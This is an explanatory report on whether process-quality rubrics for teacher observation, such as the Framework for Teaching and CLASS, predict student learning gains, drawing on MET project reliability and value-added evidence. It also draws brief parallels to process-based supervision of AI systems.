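# Do process-quality rubrics predict real outcomes? Evidence from teacher evaluation and tutoring, and what it means for supervising AI

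## The question, the measures and the order of the checks

A process rubric is a written scoring guide for how someone does a piece of work. A rater watches or reads the work, compares it with descriptions of weaker and stronger performance, and scores it. Schools use these rubrics to evaluate teachers, and AI companies use them to train and judge their systems. The score doesn't measure the outcome of the work, such as what the students learned or whether the AI's answer was correct and useful.

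People score the process because outcomes are often slow to appear, noisy or expensive to measure. For example, a school principal may have to decide in March whether a new mathematics teacher is doing well. The end-of-year test is two months away, and its results will depend heavily on what the students knew before they had this teacher. Any effect on their later education will take years to appear. But the principal can watch a lesson now and note how the teacher explains ideas, asks questions and keeps order.

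An AI trainer, who grades a model's answers so that developers can adjust the model, faces the same difficulty. Some answers are easy to check, such as a computer program that either passes its tests or fails them. But if the model has written a long analysis of a drug's side effects, the trainer may have neither the expertise nor the months needed to find out whether the conclusion is right. The trainer can still read the steps and judge whether each one follows from the last. AI researchers use "process-based supervision" to mean training or judging a system on the steps it takes, and "outcome-based supervision" to mean training or judging it on its results alone. Process-based supervision is most appealing for work whose results nobody can check.

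In both classrooms and AI training, the rubric score is a proxy for what we care about. Whether it is a good proxy is an empirical question, and schools have studied it more thoroughly than most fields because they have many test scores to compare with the ratings. The central study is the Measures of Effective Teaching (MET) project. The Bill & Melinda Gates Foundation funded it, and nearly 3,000 US teachers volunteered to take part.

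Researchers usually express the link between a rubric and an outcome as a correlation, a number between −1 and 1. At 1 the two measures rise together in a perfect straight line, and at 0 they have no straight-line relationship. Squaring the correlation gives the share of the variation in one measure that the other accounts for, so a correlation of 0.3 leaves 91 per cent of the variation unaccounted for.

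Tests use different scales, so researchers convert scores to standard deviations (SDs), the usual measure of how spread out scores are. When scores follow a bell curve, about two-thirds of students fall within one SD of the average. An effect size is the difference an intervention makes, in SDs. An effect of 0.25 SD would lift a student from the 50th percentile to about the 60th. The MET project's *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* (2012) equates 0.25 SD with nine months of schooling. The researchers applied this rough conversion to every test because they had no separate figure for each.

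### Five rubrics for watching a lesson

Charlotte Danielson of the Danielson Group developed the Framework for Teaching (FFT), an example of a process-quality rubric. The version in the MET project has eight components, and the rater places the lesson at one of four levels on each. One component is the teacher's use of questioning and discussion. Questioning counts as poor when the teacher asks yes-or-no questions in quick succession, leaves little time to think and involves only a few students. It counts as good when many students take part, have time to consider their answers and have to reveal their reasoning.

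The policy brief version of the MET project's *Gathering Feedback for Teaching* gives a classroom example for each level of questioning. In an "unsatisfactory" lesson, the teacher points to a slide and asks what it says. A "basic" lesson mixes questions with one correct answer and more demanding ones. In a "proficient" lesson, most questions are open, such as what might have happened if the American colonies had lost their war of independence. The "distinguished" level requires students to start asking such questions themselves, for example by asking classmates for another way to work something out. Only 34 per cent of MET raters' scores for questioning were proficient or above, compared with more than two-thirds of their scores for managing student behaviour.

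To score questioning, a rater has to judge how demanding a question is and how many students it reached. The rubric's levels also rest on the theory that students learn more when they reason aloud, which may not be true. The MET project therefore treated each of its five rubrics as a set of hypotheses about what effective teaching looks like.

| Rubric | Subject in the MET project | What it looks for | Scale |
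|---|---|---|---|
| Framework for Teaching (FFT) | Mathematics and English | Intellectual engagement, with students building their own understanding | 8 components, 4 points |
| Classroom Assessment Scoring System (CLASS) | Mathematics and English | The quality of interactions between teacher and students, including emotional climate | 12 competencies, 7 points |
| Mathematical Quality of Instruction (MQI) | Mathematics | Accurate content and teaching that focuses on mathematical meaning | 6 elements, 3 points |
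| UTeach Teacher Observation Protocol (UTOP) | Mathematics | Sound content and well-run lessons, whether the teaching is direct or built on inquiry | 22 subsections, 5 points |
| Protocol for Language Arts Teaching Observations (PLATO) | English | Modelling, explicit teaching of reading and writing strategies, and guided practice | 6 elements, 4 points |

The project shortened some of these rubrics so that a large workforce could score lessons from video. The full PLATO, for instance, has 13 elements, and the full MQI divides its six elements into 24 parts, each with its own score.

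### Value-added as the outcome

To test a rubric against student learning, researchers need a way to measure learning. End-of-year scores don't work because a teacher whose students arrived well ahead would look good without teaching them anything. Most studies use value-added, a statistical estimate of how much more a teacher's students gained than similar students would be expected to gain. The MET researchers calculated it as follows.

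1. They rescaled the scores within each district, subject, year and grade so that the average was 0 and the SD was 1.
2. They predicted each student's end-of-year score from the student's score the year before, the student's background (such as special education status or eligibility for subsidised lunches), and the average prior score and background of the classmates.
3. They subtracted the predicted score from the actual one. What remained was the surprise: how far the student had moved ahead of, or fallen behind, similar students with similar classmates.
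4. They averaged the surprises over all of a teacher's students in that subject and year.

In symbols, with a to d standing for weights that the statistical model estimates from the data:

score = a × prior score + b × background + c × classmates' prior scores + d × classmates' background + surprise

If the model predicts a score of 0.10 for a student and she scores 0.30, she is 0.20 above her prediction. If the students in her class score 0.05 above their predictions on average, the teacher's value-added is 0.05 SD, or a little under two months of schooling on the MET conversion. The average teacher has a value-added near zero by construction, so the measure compares teachers with one another and cannot show whether teaching as a whole has improved. Among the MET volunteers in 2009–10, value-added for the middle half of teachers ranged from about −0.14 to 0.14 SD in mathematics and from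 −0.09 to 0.10 SD in English.

Value-added is itself a proxy, since parents and taxpayers want more from a school than good test results. The best-known evidence for treating it as an outcome comes from *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers II* (Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff, 2013), which linked the school records of about a million children in one large city, since identified as New York, to US tax records. A single year with a teacher whose value-added was one SD higher, measured across teachers, raised the probability of attending college at age 20 by 0.82 percentage points, from an average of 37 per cent, and raised earnings at age 28 by 1.3 per cent. The benefit to test scores faded fast in the following grades, but the gain in adult earnings was about as large as the original test gain would have predicted.

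Two research designs support the college result. In the first, Chetty and colleagues compared students with similar prior scores and backgrounds. In the second, they used staff turnover. When a teacher with high value-added leaves a school, the next cohort in that grade gets weaker teaching on average, so they checked whether fewer of its students went on to college. This design gave an effect of 0.86 points, almost the same as the first. It could not give a usable estimate for earnings, so the 1.3 per cent earnings effect comes only from comparing similar students. It therefore depends on the assumption that no unmeasured difference between those students explains it, which Chetty and colleagues called a very strong assumption.

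Rothstein (2017), in *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, repeated the analysis with data from North Carolina. He reproduced the main results but disputed what they meant. If teacher turnover were as good as random, a rise in the average value-added of a grade's teachers should be unrelated to how the incoming students had scored the year before, under other teachers. In North Carolina the two were related, with a slope of 0.144 instead of zero. When Rothstein controlled for differences between teachers' students, the long-run effects estimated by comparing similar students shrank by 33 to 80 per cent, depending on the outcome. When he controlled for student preparation, none of the long-run effects he estimated from turnover differed significantly from zero.

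Chetty, Friedman and Rockoff (2017) argued in their published reply, also titled *Measuring the Impacts of Teachers*, that Rothstein's test is flawed because value-added is calculated from past test scores, so one lucky year can raise both sides of the comparison. When they left out teachers who had taught the same students the year before, the corresponding slope in New York fell from 0.171 to a statistically insignificant 0.052. This does not explain the imbalance Rothstein also found in family income and ethnicity, which do not come from tests. Chetty and colleagues had checked for a similar imbalance in New York, using parents' income and other measures, and found none.

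The two sides nearly agree on how much value-added reflects teaching. Chetty and colleagues interpret every estimate in the dispute to mean that at least 86 per cent of the differences in value-added come from teachers' real effects on achievement, and Rothstein's preferred figure is about 85 per cent. That is accurate enough for testing a rubric, because the test needs value-added to be right on average across many teachers, not for each one. The claims about adult life deserve less confidence, and the earnings figure deserves the least.

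Greek public high schools assign students and teachers to classes at random, which avoids the dispute over which students get which teachers. *Alternative Measures of Teachers' Value Added and Impact on Short and Long-Term Outcomes* (Lavy and Megalokonomou, 2024) found that in 21 of these schools, a teacher one SD higher in value-added raised test scores by about 0.20 SD and the likelihood of going on to university by 7 percentage points. The effect on university enrollment is much larger than in New York, partly because Greek universities admit students on their national exam results, so a teacher who raises exam scores raises admissions almost automatically.

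Test-based value-added also misses much of a teacher's effect on students. In *How to Measure a Teacher*, Backes, Cowan and colleagues (2024) built a second measure for teachers in Massachusetts from their students' absences, suspensions, course grades and progress to the next grade. Its correlation with test-based value-added was only 0.10, and six earlier studies tabulated in the paper found similarly weak correlations between the two kinds of measure, from 0.04 to 0.21. A teacher one SD higher on the test measure raised enrolment at selective colleges by 0.4 percentage points but had no clear effect on whether students went to college at all, whereas a teacher one SD higher on the other measure raised college enrolment by 1.1 points. A rubric could therefore fail to predict test gains and still identify teachers who keep students in education.

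A teacher's measured effect also depends on which test is used. The MET researchers gave students a second mathematics test, one of conceptual understanding, and teachers' stable effects on it correlated at 0.45 with their effects on the state test. *Making Teaching Last* (Gilraine and Pope, 2021) replaced same-year scores with scores from later years and found in simulations that policies based on the new measure worked about twice as well. Economists still use value-added, increasingly with several outcomes at once. *Welfare Added?* (Eastmond, Ricks and colleagues, 2026) estimates that matching teachers to students on such measures would raise average lifetime earnings by $2,800 in present value.

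### How noisy value-added is

A teacher's value-added in one year only weakly predicts the same teacher's value-added in the next. Among the MET volunteers, the correlation between 2008–09 and 2009–10 was 0.48 in mathematics and 0.20 in English. A few disruptive students, a bad flu season or a dog barking outside on test day can change a class average.

The MET project pointed out that these correlations understate how closely one year's figure tracks a teacher's underlying value-added. Suppose that measured value-added in each year is the sum of a stable part, which is the underlying value-added, and an error that is unrelated from one year to the next. Only the stable part is common to both years, so the correlation between them equals the share of the variation that the stable part accounts for, which is the measure's reliability. One year's figure correlates more strongly with the stable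 part itself, because only one side of that comparison contains error. This correlation is the square root of the reliability, about 0.69 in mathematics and 0.45 in English. Baseball batting averages are consistent with this reasoning. They correlate at 0.58 from one season to the next, but a single season correlates at about 0.75 with the career average, close to the square root of 0.58.

Researchers can use the same algebra to correct a correlation for noise, which means estimating how strong it would be if one or both measures were free of error. To correct for the noise in value-added, they divide a rubric's observed correlation with value-added by the square root of value-added's reliability. An observed correlation of 0.10 would become 0.14 in mathematics and 0.22 in English. Corrected correlations can be much larger than raw ones, so a reader needs to know which kind a study reports.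 The correction also removes only the error that changes from year to year. If a school gives the same teacher unusually keen students every September, that stable advantage remains part of the teacher's estimated underlying value-added.

### The design of the MET project

The 2012 analysis covered 1,333 of the MET volunteers, who taught mathematics or English in grades 4 to 8 and had agreed to let the researchers randomly assign classes to them the following year. They worked in six districts: Charlotte-Mecklenburg, Dallas, Denver, Hillsborough County in Florida, Memphis and New York City. Each teacher recorded four to eight lessons over the year with a panoramic camera that needed no crew. The researchers also collected test scores and survey answers from more than 44,500 students.

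Raters scored all 7,491 videos of lessons on FFT, CLASS and the rubric for the lesson's subject, MQI or PLATO. They also scored 1,000 of the mathematics lessons on UTOP. Earlier research had mostly relied on small teams around the people who wrote the rubrics, which made it hard to tell whether raters could identify good teaching because of the rubric or because of its developers' expertise. The Educational Testing Service therefore recruited and trained more than 900 observers, most of them current or former teachers. For every rubric except UTOP, whose developers ran their own training, candidates had to score a set of videos and come close enough to experts' scores before they could start. On average, 77 per cent passed within two attempts, and those who did had to pass a shorter test at the start of every shift.

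The researchers compared each teacher's ratings with the gains of students from another class or school year, never with those of the students in the rated videos. An unruly class can lower both the observer's ratings and the students' test results, so comparing the two within that class would make the rubric look more predictive than it is.

Three features of the project limit how far its results apply to ordinary schools. No teacher's pay or job depended on the scores. The raters had no personal relationship with the teachers, unlike a principal who evaluates her own staff. The teachers were also volunteers. Their value-added scores had the same average as those of their colleagues in the same districts but varied somewhat less, which would tend to weaken correlations a little compared with the full workforce.

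### The checks, in order

Anyone who means to rely on a process rubric should first check whether its scores are stable, meaning that a different rater on a different day would give the same person much the same score. Instability limits the correlations that later checks can find, because no measure can be expected to correlate with anything more strongly than the square root of its reliability. Single observations in the MET project had reliabilities of 0.37 at most.

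If the score is stable enough, the next check is whether it correlates with the outcome. A correlation may still come from confounding, where a third factor drives both measures. For example, attentive students make a lesson look better and also learn more, whoever teaches them. Ruling out confounding requires random assignment or something close to it.

Causation is harder to show. Teachers with high ratings may get better results because they know their subject well, and the practices in the rubric may just be common among such teachers. If so, coaching a weaker teacher to ask open questions would raise the rating without improving students' learning. To find out, researchers have to change the practice and see whether the outcome changes too.

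A rubric that passes these checks in a research project has done so when nobody had much reason to game it. Once a salary or an AI's training signal depends on the score, the easiest way to raise it may have nothing to do with better work, so behaviour under those stakes needs a separate check.

Direct outcome trials come last. In tutoring, for example, researchers can give the programme to a randomly chosen group of students and compare their test scores with those of the rest. These trials are slower and more expensive than having an observer score sessions with a rubric, but their results don't depend on any rubric being right.

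## Checking that the rubric score is stable

Suppose a principal watches one lesson and scores the teacher 2.8 out of 4 on FFT. Another trained observer watching a different lesson that week might have given a 2.2. If scores often vary this much, the school learns little about the teacher from either one.

A rubric's reliability is the share of the variation in its scores that reflects lasting differences between teachers. Many school systems instead check how often two raters give the same lesson the same score. This is a narrower check, because raters can agree completely about a lesson that was nothing like the teacher's usual work.

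Several things besides the teacher can affect a score. Some raters are harsher than others. A lesson that introduces fractions gives more room for discussion than a revision lesson before a test. One class may be livelier than another. Chance can affect the score too, including how a rater happens to react to a particular lesson.

### Splitting the variation among its sources

Researchers use generalizability theory to work out how much each source contributes to differences in scores. They have several raters score several lessons by each teacher, so they can compare scores that differ in only one respect. The lesson can't explain why two raters score it differently, and the raters probably don't explain why a teacher's average score across many raters still changes from lesson to lesson.

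Hill, Charalambous and Kraft (2012), in *When Rater Reliability Is Not Enough*, examined how stable scores are on the mathematics rubric MQI. Nine raters each scored the same 24 lessons, three from each of eight middle-school teachers. For the part of the rubric that covers the richness of the mathematics, such as whether the teacher explains why a procedure works, lasting differences between teachers accounted for 43 per cent of the variation in scores. Changes from lesson to lesson accounted for 11 per cent, differences in how harshly raters scored overall for 6 per cent, and raters' tendencies to score particular teachers higher or lower for 8 per cent. The other 33 per cent came from raters' reactions to particular lessons and from chance.

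The study also showed that agreement rates can be misleading. Raters gave matching scores for major mathematical errors 85 per cent of the time, above the conventional 80 per cent threshold, but lasting differences between teachers accounted for only 13 per cent of the variation on that item. Major errors were rare, so raters were mostly agreeing that there were none. For the use of precise mathematical language, raters matched only 55 per cent of the time, but lasting differences between teachers accounted for 42 per cent of the variation, the most of any item in the richness group.

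The MET project split the variation in the same way for all five of its rubrics, using teachers who taught more than one class.

| Rubric | Teacher | Class | Lesson | Rater | Remainder | Reliability, 1 lesson | 2 lessons | 4 lessons |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FFT | 37% | 4% | 10% | 6% | 43% | 0.37 | 0.53 | 0.67 |
| PLATO | 34% | 0% | 20% | 10% | 36% | 0.34 | 0.50 | 0.67 |
| CLASS | 31% | 0% | 27% | 8% | 34% | 0.31 | 0.47 | 0.63 |
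| UTOP | 30% | 0% | 15% | 3% | 53% | 0.30 | 0.46 | 0.63 |
| MQI | 14% | 0% | 26% | 13% | 48% | 0.14 | 0.24 | 0.39 |

The reliabilities assume that a different rater scores each lesson. A single item can be less reliable than the full rubric. The questioning component of FFT, for example, had a reliability of only 0.15 when scored on one lesson.

Scores depended little on which class the teacher was teaching. For most of the rubrics, they also depended little on how harsh a rater was in general, perhaps because training can limit harshness. The remaining variation was the largest share for every rubric, and much of it came from raters disagreeing about particular lessons. Rater A would score one lesson higher than rater B did and the next lesson lower, so a district can't correct for the disagreement by adding points to its harsh raters' scores.

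Lesson-to-lesson changes also limit how reliable a score from one lesson can be, however many raters score it. If unlimited raters scored a single lesson on CLASS, the noise from raters would average out, but the lesson's 27 per cent would remain. Reliability could not exceed 31 ÷ (31 + 27), or 0.53.

MQI was much more reliable in the study by Hill and colleagues, where one rater scoring one lesson gave a reliability of 0.45 for richness. They chose teachers whose mathematical knowledge varied widely, which makes real differences easier to detect, and trained a small group of raters for two days. The MET project used a shortened MQI and trained its raters online, and those raters reported trouble seeing the whiteboard in about a fifth of the videos. Hill and colleagues therefore argue that it is misleading to speak of a rubric's reliability, because reliability also depends on the raters,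 their training and the schedule of visits.

The MET figures are nonetheless typical. *The Reliability of Classroom Observations and Student Surveys in Non-Research Settings* (Ganimian, Ho and Campos Quintero, 2026) reviewed 15 earlier studies and found a median reliability of 0.38 for a single observation. The estimates ranged from 0 to 0.81, and about three-quarters were below 0.50.

### What averaging achieves

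Averaging several observations raises reliability because the noise partly cancels out. Let r be the reliability of one observation, and set the total variance of a single score to 1. Lasting differences between teachers then contribute r, and noise contributes 1 − r. If the errors are independent, averaging k observations leaves the teachers' part alone and divides the noise by k. This gives the Spearman–Brown formula:

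reliability of the average = r ÷ (r + (1 − r)/k) = k × r ÷ (1 + (k − 1) × r)

For FFT, with r = 0.37 and four observations, the formula gives 1.48 ÷ 2.11, or 0.70. MET reports a slightly lower figure, 0.67, because it assumes that all four lessons come from the same class, so the influence of that class doesn't average out. For MQI, with r = 0.14, the formula gives 0.56 ÷ 1.42, or 0.39, which matches the MET figure. Raising the MQI result to 0.65 would take 12 observations.

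Each extra observation raises reliability by less than the one before. The formula gives a gain of 0.17 for a second FFT observation and 0.06 for a fourth.

Guarino and Stacy (2012), in *Review of Gathering Feedback for Teaching*, used these numbers to work out how often a teacher whose true quality is one SD above average would score below average. At a reliability of 0.37, this would happen about 22 per cent of the time.

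The calculation assumes that true quality and noise both follow bell curves and are unrelated. The SD of the noise, measured in SDs of true quality, is then the square root of (1 − r)/r, where r is the reliability. When r is 0.37, the noise SD is 1.30. The teacher is one SD above average in true quality, which is only 0.77 noise SDs, so noise lowers the score to below average 22 per cent of the time. When r is 0.67, the noise SD is 0.70 and the risk falls to 8 per cent. At MQI's 0.14, the risk would be 34 per cent.

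Guarino and Stacy considered even a score with a reliability of 0.67 "far from definitive", particularly for high-stakes decisions. The risk of misclassification is greater for teachers nearer the average. At the same reliability, a teacher half an SD above average would score below average about 24 per cent of the time. How much error a school can tolerate depends on how it uses the score. The MET researchers thought one observation might be enough to give an experienced teacher suggestions, but that decisions about promotion or retention needed several.

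### More lessons or more raters

The Spearman–Brown formula assumes that errors are independent, which is unlikely if the same person makes every visit. Ho and Kane (2013) tested this in *The Reliability of Classroom Observations by School Personnel*, a study in Hillsborough County, Florida. In it, 53 principals and assistant principals and 76 peer observers scored videos of lessons by 67 teachers. The peer observers were teachers on leave from the classroom to observe in several schools. Each of the 129 observers scored 24 lessons, producing more than 3,000 scores.

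The MET project's *Ensuring Fair and Reliable Measures of Effective Teaching* (2013) reports a reliability of 0.51 for one lesson scored by an administrator from the teacher's own school. When the same administrator scored a second lesson, reliability rose to 0.58. When a different administrator from the school scored the second lesson, it rose to 0.67, almost exactly the 0.68 that the formula predicts. Using a different administrator helped more partly because an observer who liked a teacher's early lessons tended to score the later ones more generously.

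A second observer doesn't need to stay for the whole lesson. Scores from the first 15 minutes were about 60 per cent as reliable as scores from a full lesson and took a third of the time. One full observation by an administrator plus three 15-minute observations by different peers also gave a reliability of 0.67. Short visits are less suitable as the only source of scores, because some FFT practices often don't appear in the first 15 minutes. In the MQI study, cutting lessons to their first 30 minutes hardly changed the reliability of scores for mathematical errors, but reduced it from 0.46 to 0.32 for students' participation in reasoning.

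The reliability of a score also depends on whether the school wants to rank teachers or hold them to a fixed standard. If the same raters score everyone, a harsh rater lowers all the scores equally and the ranking doesn't change. Against a fixed standard, the harshness counts as error. With three lessons and two raters per lesson, Hill and colleagues estimated a reliability of 0.81 for ranking teachers on student participation, but only 0.60 for judging them against a standard. Harshness can also distort rankings across a district when each principal scores only her own staff, because a low score may come from a weak teacher or a strict principal.

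Using one rater repeatedly can make scores look more reliable than they are. Ganimian and colleagues studied observations that a teacher-training charity in Argentina ran for its own purposes. During practice teaching, reliability was highest when the same fellow trainee scored both of a teacher's lessons and lowest when a different trainee scored each. But only one person scored each lesson, so the researchers couldn't separate the rater's severity from the teacher's quality. For example, a friend who scored both lessons generously would make the teacher look consistently good. The finding therefore doesn't necessarily contradict the Hillsborough result.

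### Principals, outsiders and certification

Principals know their teachers, which could make their scores better informed or more biased. On the four-point scale in Hillsborough, administrators rated their own teachers about 0.1 points higher than administrators from other schools did and 0.2 points higher than peers did, but all three groups ranked the teachers in a similar order. Administrators also saw larger differences between their own teachers than the other raters did, which raised reliability.

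Brookings' *Evaluating Teachers with Classroom Observations* (2016), however, concludes that outside observers' ratings are more valid than principals' and recommends at least one visit a year from a trained outsider. Both findings can be true, because two administrators who share their school's opinion of a teacher will agree with each other, and their agreement counts as reliability even where the opinion is wrong. The Hillsborough scores also had no consequences for the teachers, so they can't show how principals behave when a job is at stake.

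Certification tests are meant to keep out poor raters. To score FFT for the MET project, candidates had to match the experts' scores exactly at least half the time and miss by two or more points no more than a quarter of the time. *Monitoring Rater Quality in Observational Systems* examined how well such tests work, using MET videos that experts had already scored. The raters' typical error was about as large as the standard deviation of raters' scores across all lessons, or larger. An error of that size can move an average lesson to the 16th or 84th percentile.

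Differences in raters' overall accuracy explained less than 10 per cent of the variation in these errors. Most raters were accurate on some videos and far off on others. Certification tests typically use about five videos, but a precise estimate of one rater's accuracy would often need more than 20. Dismissing the raters who fail may therefore improve the scores very little. The Hillsborough results suggest that a district would gain more by sending a second observer to each teacher.

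### Auditing the scores

A district can measure the reliability of its own scores without repeating these studies. The MET project proposed the following audit.

1. The district draws a random sample of about 100 teachers.
2. An observer from elsewhere in the district, who has no relationship with the teacher and hasn't seen the official score, visits each one once. The visit takes place on a different day from the official observations, and the observer uses the same rubric.
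3. The district compares the two sets of scores:

reliability of official scores = covariance of impartial and official scores ÷ variance of official scores

The covariance measures how much the two scores rise and fall together. As with two years of value-added, independent scores share only the teacher's underlying level, so their covariance estimates how much that level varies between teachers. If the official scores have a variance of 0.20 and the covariance is 0.10, the reliability is 0.10 / 0.20 = 0.5.

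The impartial observers don't have to be experts, because random error in their scores doesn't bias the covariance. A sample of 100 is enough for a district as a whole but not for each school. The result will be somewhat too high if both observers see the teacher with the same class, since the class then affects both scores. The formula also can't detect leniency that all principals share, because adding half a point to every official score changes neither the covariance nor the variance. To detect it, the district would have to compare the average official and impartial scores.

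Comparing raters can't reveal a mistake they all make. In the MET videos, between 5 and 15 per cent of the variation in error probably came from lessons that raters misjudged in the same way. Adding raters doesn't average out these shared errors, which are a particular risk when the raters are copies of one AI model.

Raters can also agree on accurate scores for something that has no bearing on learning. The MET researchers warned that if agreement becomes the goal, rubrics will drift towards items that need no judgement, such as whether class started on time or the teacher was wearing a tie. Observers would almost always agree about the tie. If some teachers always wear one and others never do, the scores would also be stable from lesson to lesson, and an audit would find them highly reliable.

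## Measuring how strongly the score goes with student gains

To find out whether a stable score is related to learning, a district has to compare teachers' scores with their students' gains. Researchers on the MET project did this for all five rubrics. Teachers with higher scores tended to have students who gained more, but the link was weak.

### Taking the score and the gains from different classes

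The ratings and the gains always came from different classes, so that one unruly class could not lower both. A value-added model can't correct for such a class because it adjusts only for what schools record, such as earlier scores and family income.

MET researchers compared teachers' ratings from 2009–10 with the gains of students the same teachers had taught in 2008–09. For teachers with more than one class in 2009–10, they also compared the ratings from one class with the gains in another. Most of these teachers worked in middle schools, where a teacher usually teaches several classes a day.

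The table gives the correlations for mathematics. The corrected columns estimate the correlation with underlying value-added.

| Rubric | Previous year's gains, raw | Previous year's gains, corrected | Another class's gains, raw | Another class's gains, corrected |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CLASS | 0.18 | 0.25 | 0.17 | 0.24 |
| FFT | 0.13 | 0.18 | 0.13 | 0.19 |
| MQI | 0.09 | 0.12 | 0.11 | 0.16 |
| UTOP | 0.27 | 0.34 | 0.18 | 0.26 |

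FFT's raw correlation with gains is 0.13, which means its scores account for less than 2 per cent of the variation in gains. UTOP seems to track gains most closely, but its figures come from a subsample of 250 teachers. MQI scores tracked the previous year's gains more closely in that subsample than in the full sample, so some of UTOP's lead may come from the teachers rather than the rubric. In the comparison between two classes, UTOP's raw correlation was almost the same as that of CLASS.

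The correlations were weaker in English. Based on the previous year's gains, the correlations with underlying value-added were 0.12 for CLASS, 0.11 for FFT and 0.09 for PLATO. In the comparison between two classes, PLATO's correlation rose to 0.24, while the other two barely changed. The MET researchers had no clear explanation for this.

Using a second class doesn't help if a school gives the same teacher well-behaved students every year, a problem that only random assignment can solve.

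### Correcting for noise in both measures

The corrected figures come from dividing by the square root of value-added's reliability, a rule that follows from some short algebra. Let Z be a teacher's rubric score and T the teacher's underlying value-added. Measured value-added, X, is T plus an error that changes from year to year.

1. If the error is unrelated to the rubric score, Z has the same covariance with X as with T.
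2. A correlation is a covariance divided by both SDs. The correlation of Z with T is therefore the correlation of Z with X, multiplied by the SD of X and divided by the SD of T.
3. The variance of T divided by the variance of X is the reliability of value-added. The SD of X divided by the SD of T is therefore 1 divided by the square root of that reliability.

For FFT in mathematics, this gives 0.13 ÷ √0.48, or 0.19. The first step requires the rubric score and the error to be unrelated, which is why the rating and the gains come from different classes. If they came from the same class, any disruptive students in it would affect both the score and the error.

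The correction for English is less certain. The MET project reported a year-to-year correlation of 0.20, but its corrected figures for the previous year imply about 0.4. In Education Next's *Capturing the Dimensions of Effective Teaching*, Thomas Kane, one of the project's two lead authors, gives 0.36, which fits those figures much better. The 0.20 matches the correlation between two classes. Using 0.20 for the previous year as well would raise the CLASS result from 0.12 to 0.18, which is still weak.

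Guarino and Stacy questioned the correction, which assumes that value-added is unbiased. The researchers could not yet test this because they had not assigned these classes at random. The correction also assumes that errors are unrelated to a teacher's true effect, but each district used a different state test, and some tests may have favoured certain kinds of teaching. If value-added is biased, dividing by 0.69 enlarges the bias along with the real relationship.

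Rubric scores contain noise too, and the MET correlations do not correct for it. The project's reliability figures make a rough correction possible, by the same reasoning as before. FFT scores in the comparison between two classes had a reliability of 0.40, so the correlation between a noise-free FFT score and underlying value-added would be:

0.19 ÷ √0.40 = 0.30

The same calculation gives 0.37 for CLASS, 0.40 for UTOP and 0.36 for MQI. MQI's low raw correlation therefore seems to come mainly from its unreliable scores, though its estimate is very rough because it is based on a reliability of only 0.20. In English, the calculation gives only 0.15 for CLASS and 0.17 for FFT.

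Noise explains only part of the weak correlation. A correlation of 0.30 accounts for 9 per cent of the variation in underlying value-added, and one of 0.40 accounts for 16 per cent. Even if a district could use unlimited observers and lessons, observation scores would leave more than four-fifths of the variation in teachers' effects on state tests unexplained.

The fully corrected figure of 0.30 is the better guide to whether FFT describes practices that go with learning. For a principal, the relevant figure is 0.19, because she has to work with noisy scores.

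### What the correlations mean for students

MET researchers also ranked teachers by rubric score and compared the average gains of students taught by the top and bottom quarters. In mathematics, the gap in the previous year's gains ranged from 0.05 SD for MQI to 0.11 SD for UTOP. When they instead ranked teachers by the gains of one of their classes, the gap in another of their classes was 0.24 SD. The project converts that gap to nearly nine months of schooling, and FFT's gap of 0.07 SD to about two and a half months.

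These gaps follow from the correlations. On a bell curve, the average teacher in the top quarter is 1.27 SDs above the mean and the average teacher in the bottom quarter is 1.27 SDs below it, so the two are 2.54 SDs apart. If a score correlates imperfectly with underlying value-added, only part of that distance carries over:

gap in gains = 2.54 × correlation with underlying value-added × SD of teachers' effects

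Ranking teachers on past gains has a correlation of 0.69 and produces a gap of 0.24, so the SD of teachers' effects must be 0.24 ÷ (2.54 × 0.69), or about 0.137. A teacher one SD above average therefore raises students' scores by about 0.14 SD. Applying this value to the other measures gives the following gaps in another class.

| Teachers ranked on | Correlation with underlying value-added | Gap from the formula | Gap MET found |
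|---|---|---|---|
| MQI | 0.16 | 0.06 | 0.05 |
| FFT | 0.19 | 0.07 | 0.07 |
| CLASS | 0.24 | 0.08 | 0.10 |
| UTOP | 0.26 | 0.09 | 0.07 |
| Student survey | 0.37 | 0.13 | 0.13 |

A perfect measure would produce a gap of 0.35 SD. FFT captures about a fifth of that.

Such a gap could still be useful across a whole district, but it is weak evidence about any one teacher. MET researchers simulated a measure with a correlation of 0.3, higher than any rubric achieved alone in the comparison between two classes. Of the teachers it placed in the bottom quarter, 38 per cent belonged there and 14 per cent were actually in the top quarter. Random selection would put 25 per cent in each. The results were somewhat better for the lowest-scoring tenth of teachers, of whom 44 per cent were in the true bottom quarter and 10 per cent in the top.

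### What a rubric adds to other information

The MET project gave students the Tripod survey, which asks whether they agree, for example, that their class stays busy and doesn't waste time. The survey's correlation with underlying value-added in mathematics was 0.37, higher than that of any rubric. Students may be less expert than trained observers, but there are more of them and they see the teacher all year.

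The researchers used regression to predict student gains in one of a teacher's classes from three measures taken in another. In mathematics, the weights that predicted best were 0.73 for past gains, 0.18 for the student survey and 0.09 for CLASS. With FFT in place of CLASS, the rubric's weight fell to 0.04. The combination using CLASS correlated at 0.72 with underlying value-added, compared with 0.69 for past gains alone.

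Guarino and Stacy concluded that if predicting test gains is the only goal, a district might do best to drop observations. Observations are the most expensive of the three measures and add almost nothing to the prediction. This argument is weaker where a school has no test results to use. *Evaluating Teacher Effectiveness* (Kane, Taylor and colleagues, 2011) estimates that only about a quarter of US teachers worked in grades and subjects where a district could calculate value-added.

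For the other three-quarters, the options are observations, surveys or both. The MET results give only weak support for adding observations to a survey. An equal mix of the survey and CLASS had a correlation of 0.40 with underlying value-added in mathematics, slightly above the 0.37 for the survey alone. With FFT in place of CLASS, the correlation was 0.37, and with MQI it was 0.35. Giving the rubric less weight might raise these correlations a little.

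Rubric scores look better when compared with experience and master's degrees, which US districts have traditionally paid teachers for. Students of teachers with at least 12 years' experience gained only half a month more in mathematics than students of teachers with three years or less. Students of teachers with a master's degree gained about one month more than students of teachers without one. Neither difference was statistically significant. Guarino and Stacy pointed out that comparing teachers at a single point in time can understate the value of experience, for example if the most effective teachers leave for better-paid work.

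### Results from Cincinnati and England

The MET scores came from outsiders watching videos, so scores from ordinary schools are a useful comparison. Cincinnati had been running an evaluation system adapted from Danielson's work for about a decade when Kane and colleagues studied it. In an evaluation year, an experienced teacher from outside the school usually observed each teacher under review three times, and an administrator did so once.

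The researchers compared these scores with student gains in the years just before and after the evaluation. They left out the evaluation year for the same reason that MET used a second class, and they compared teachers only with colleagues in the same school. Teachers rated one point higher on the four-point scale had students whose gains were about 0.14 SD larger in reading and 0.10 SD in mathematics.

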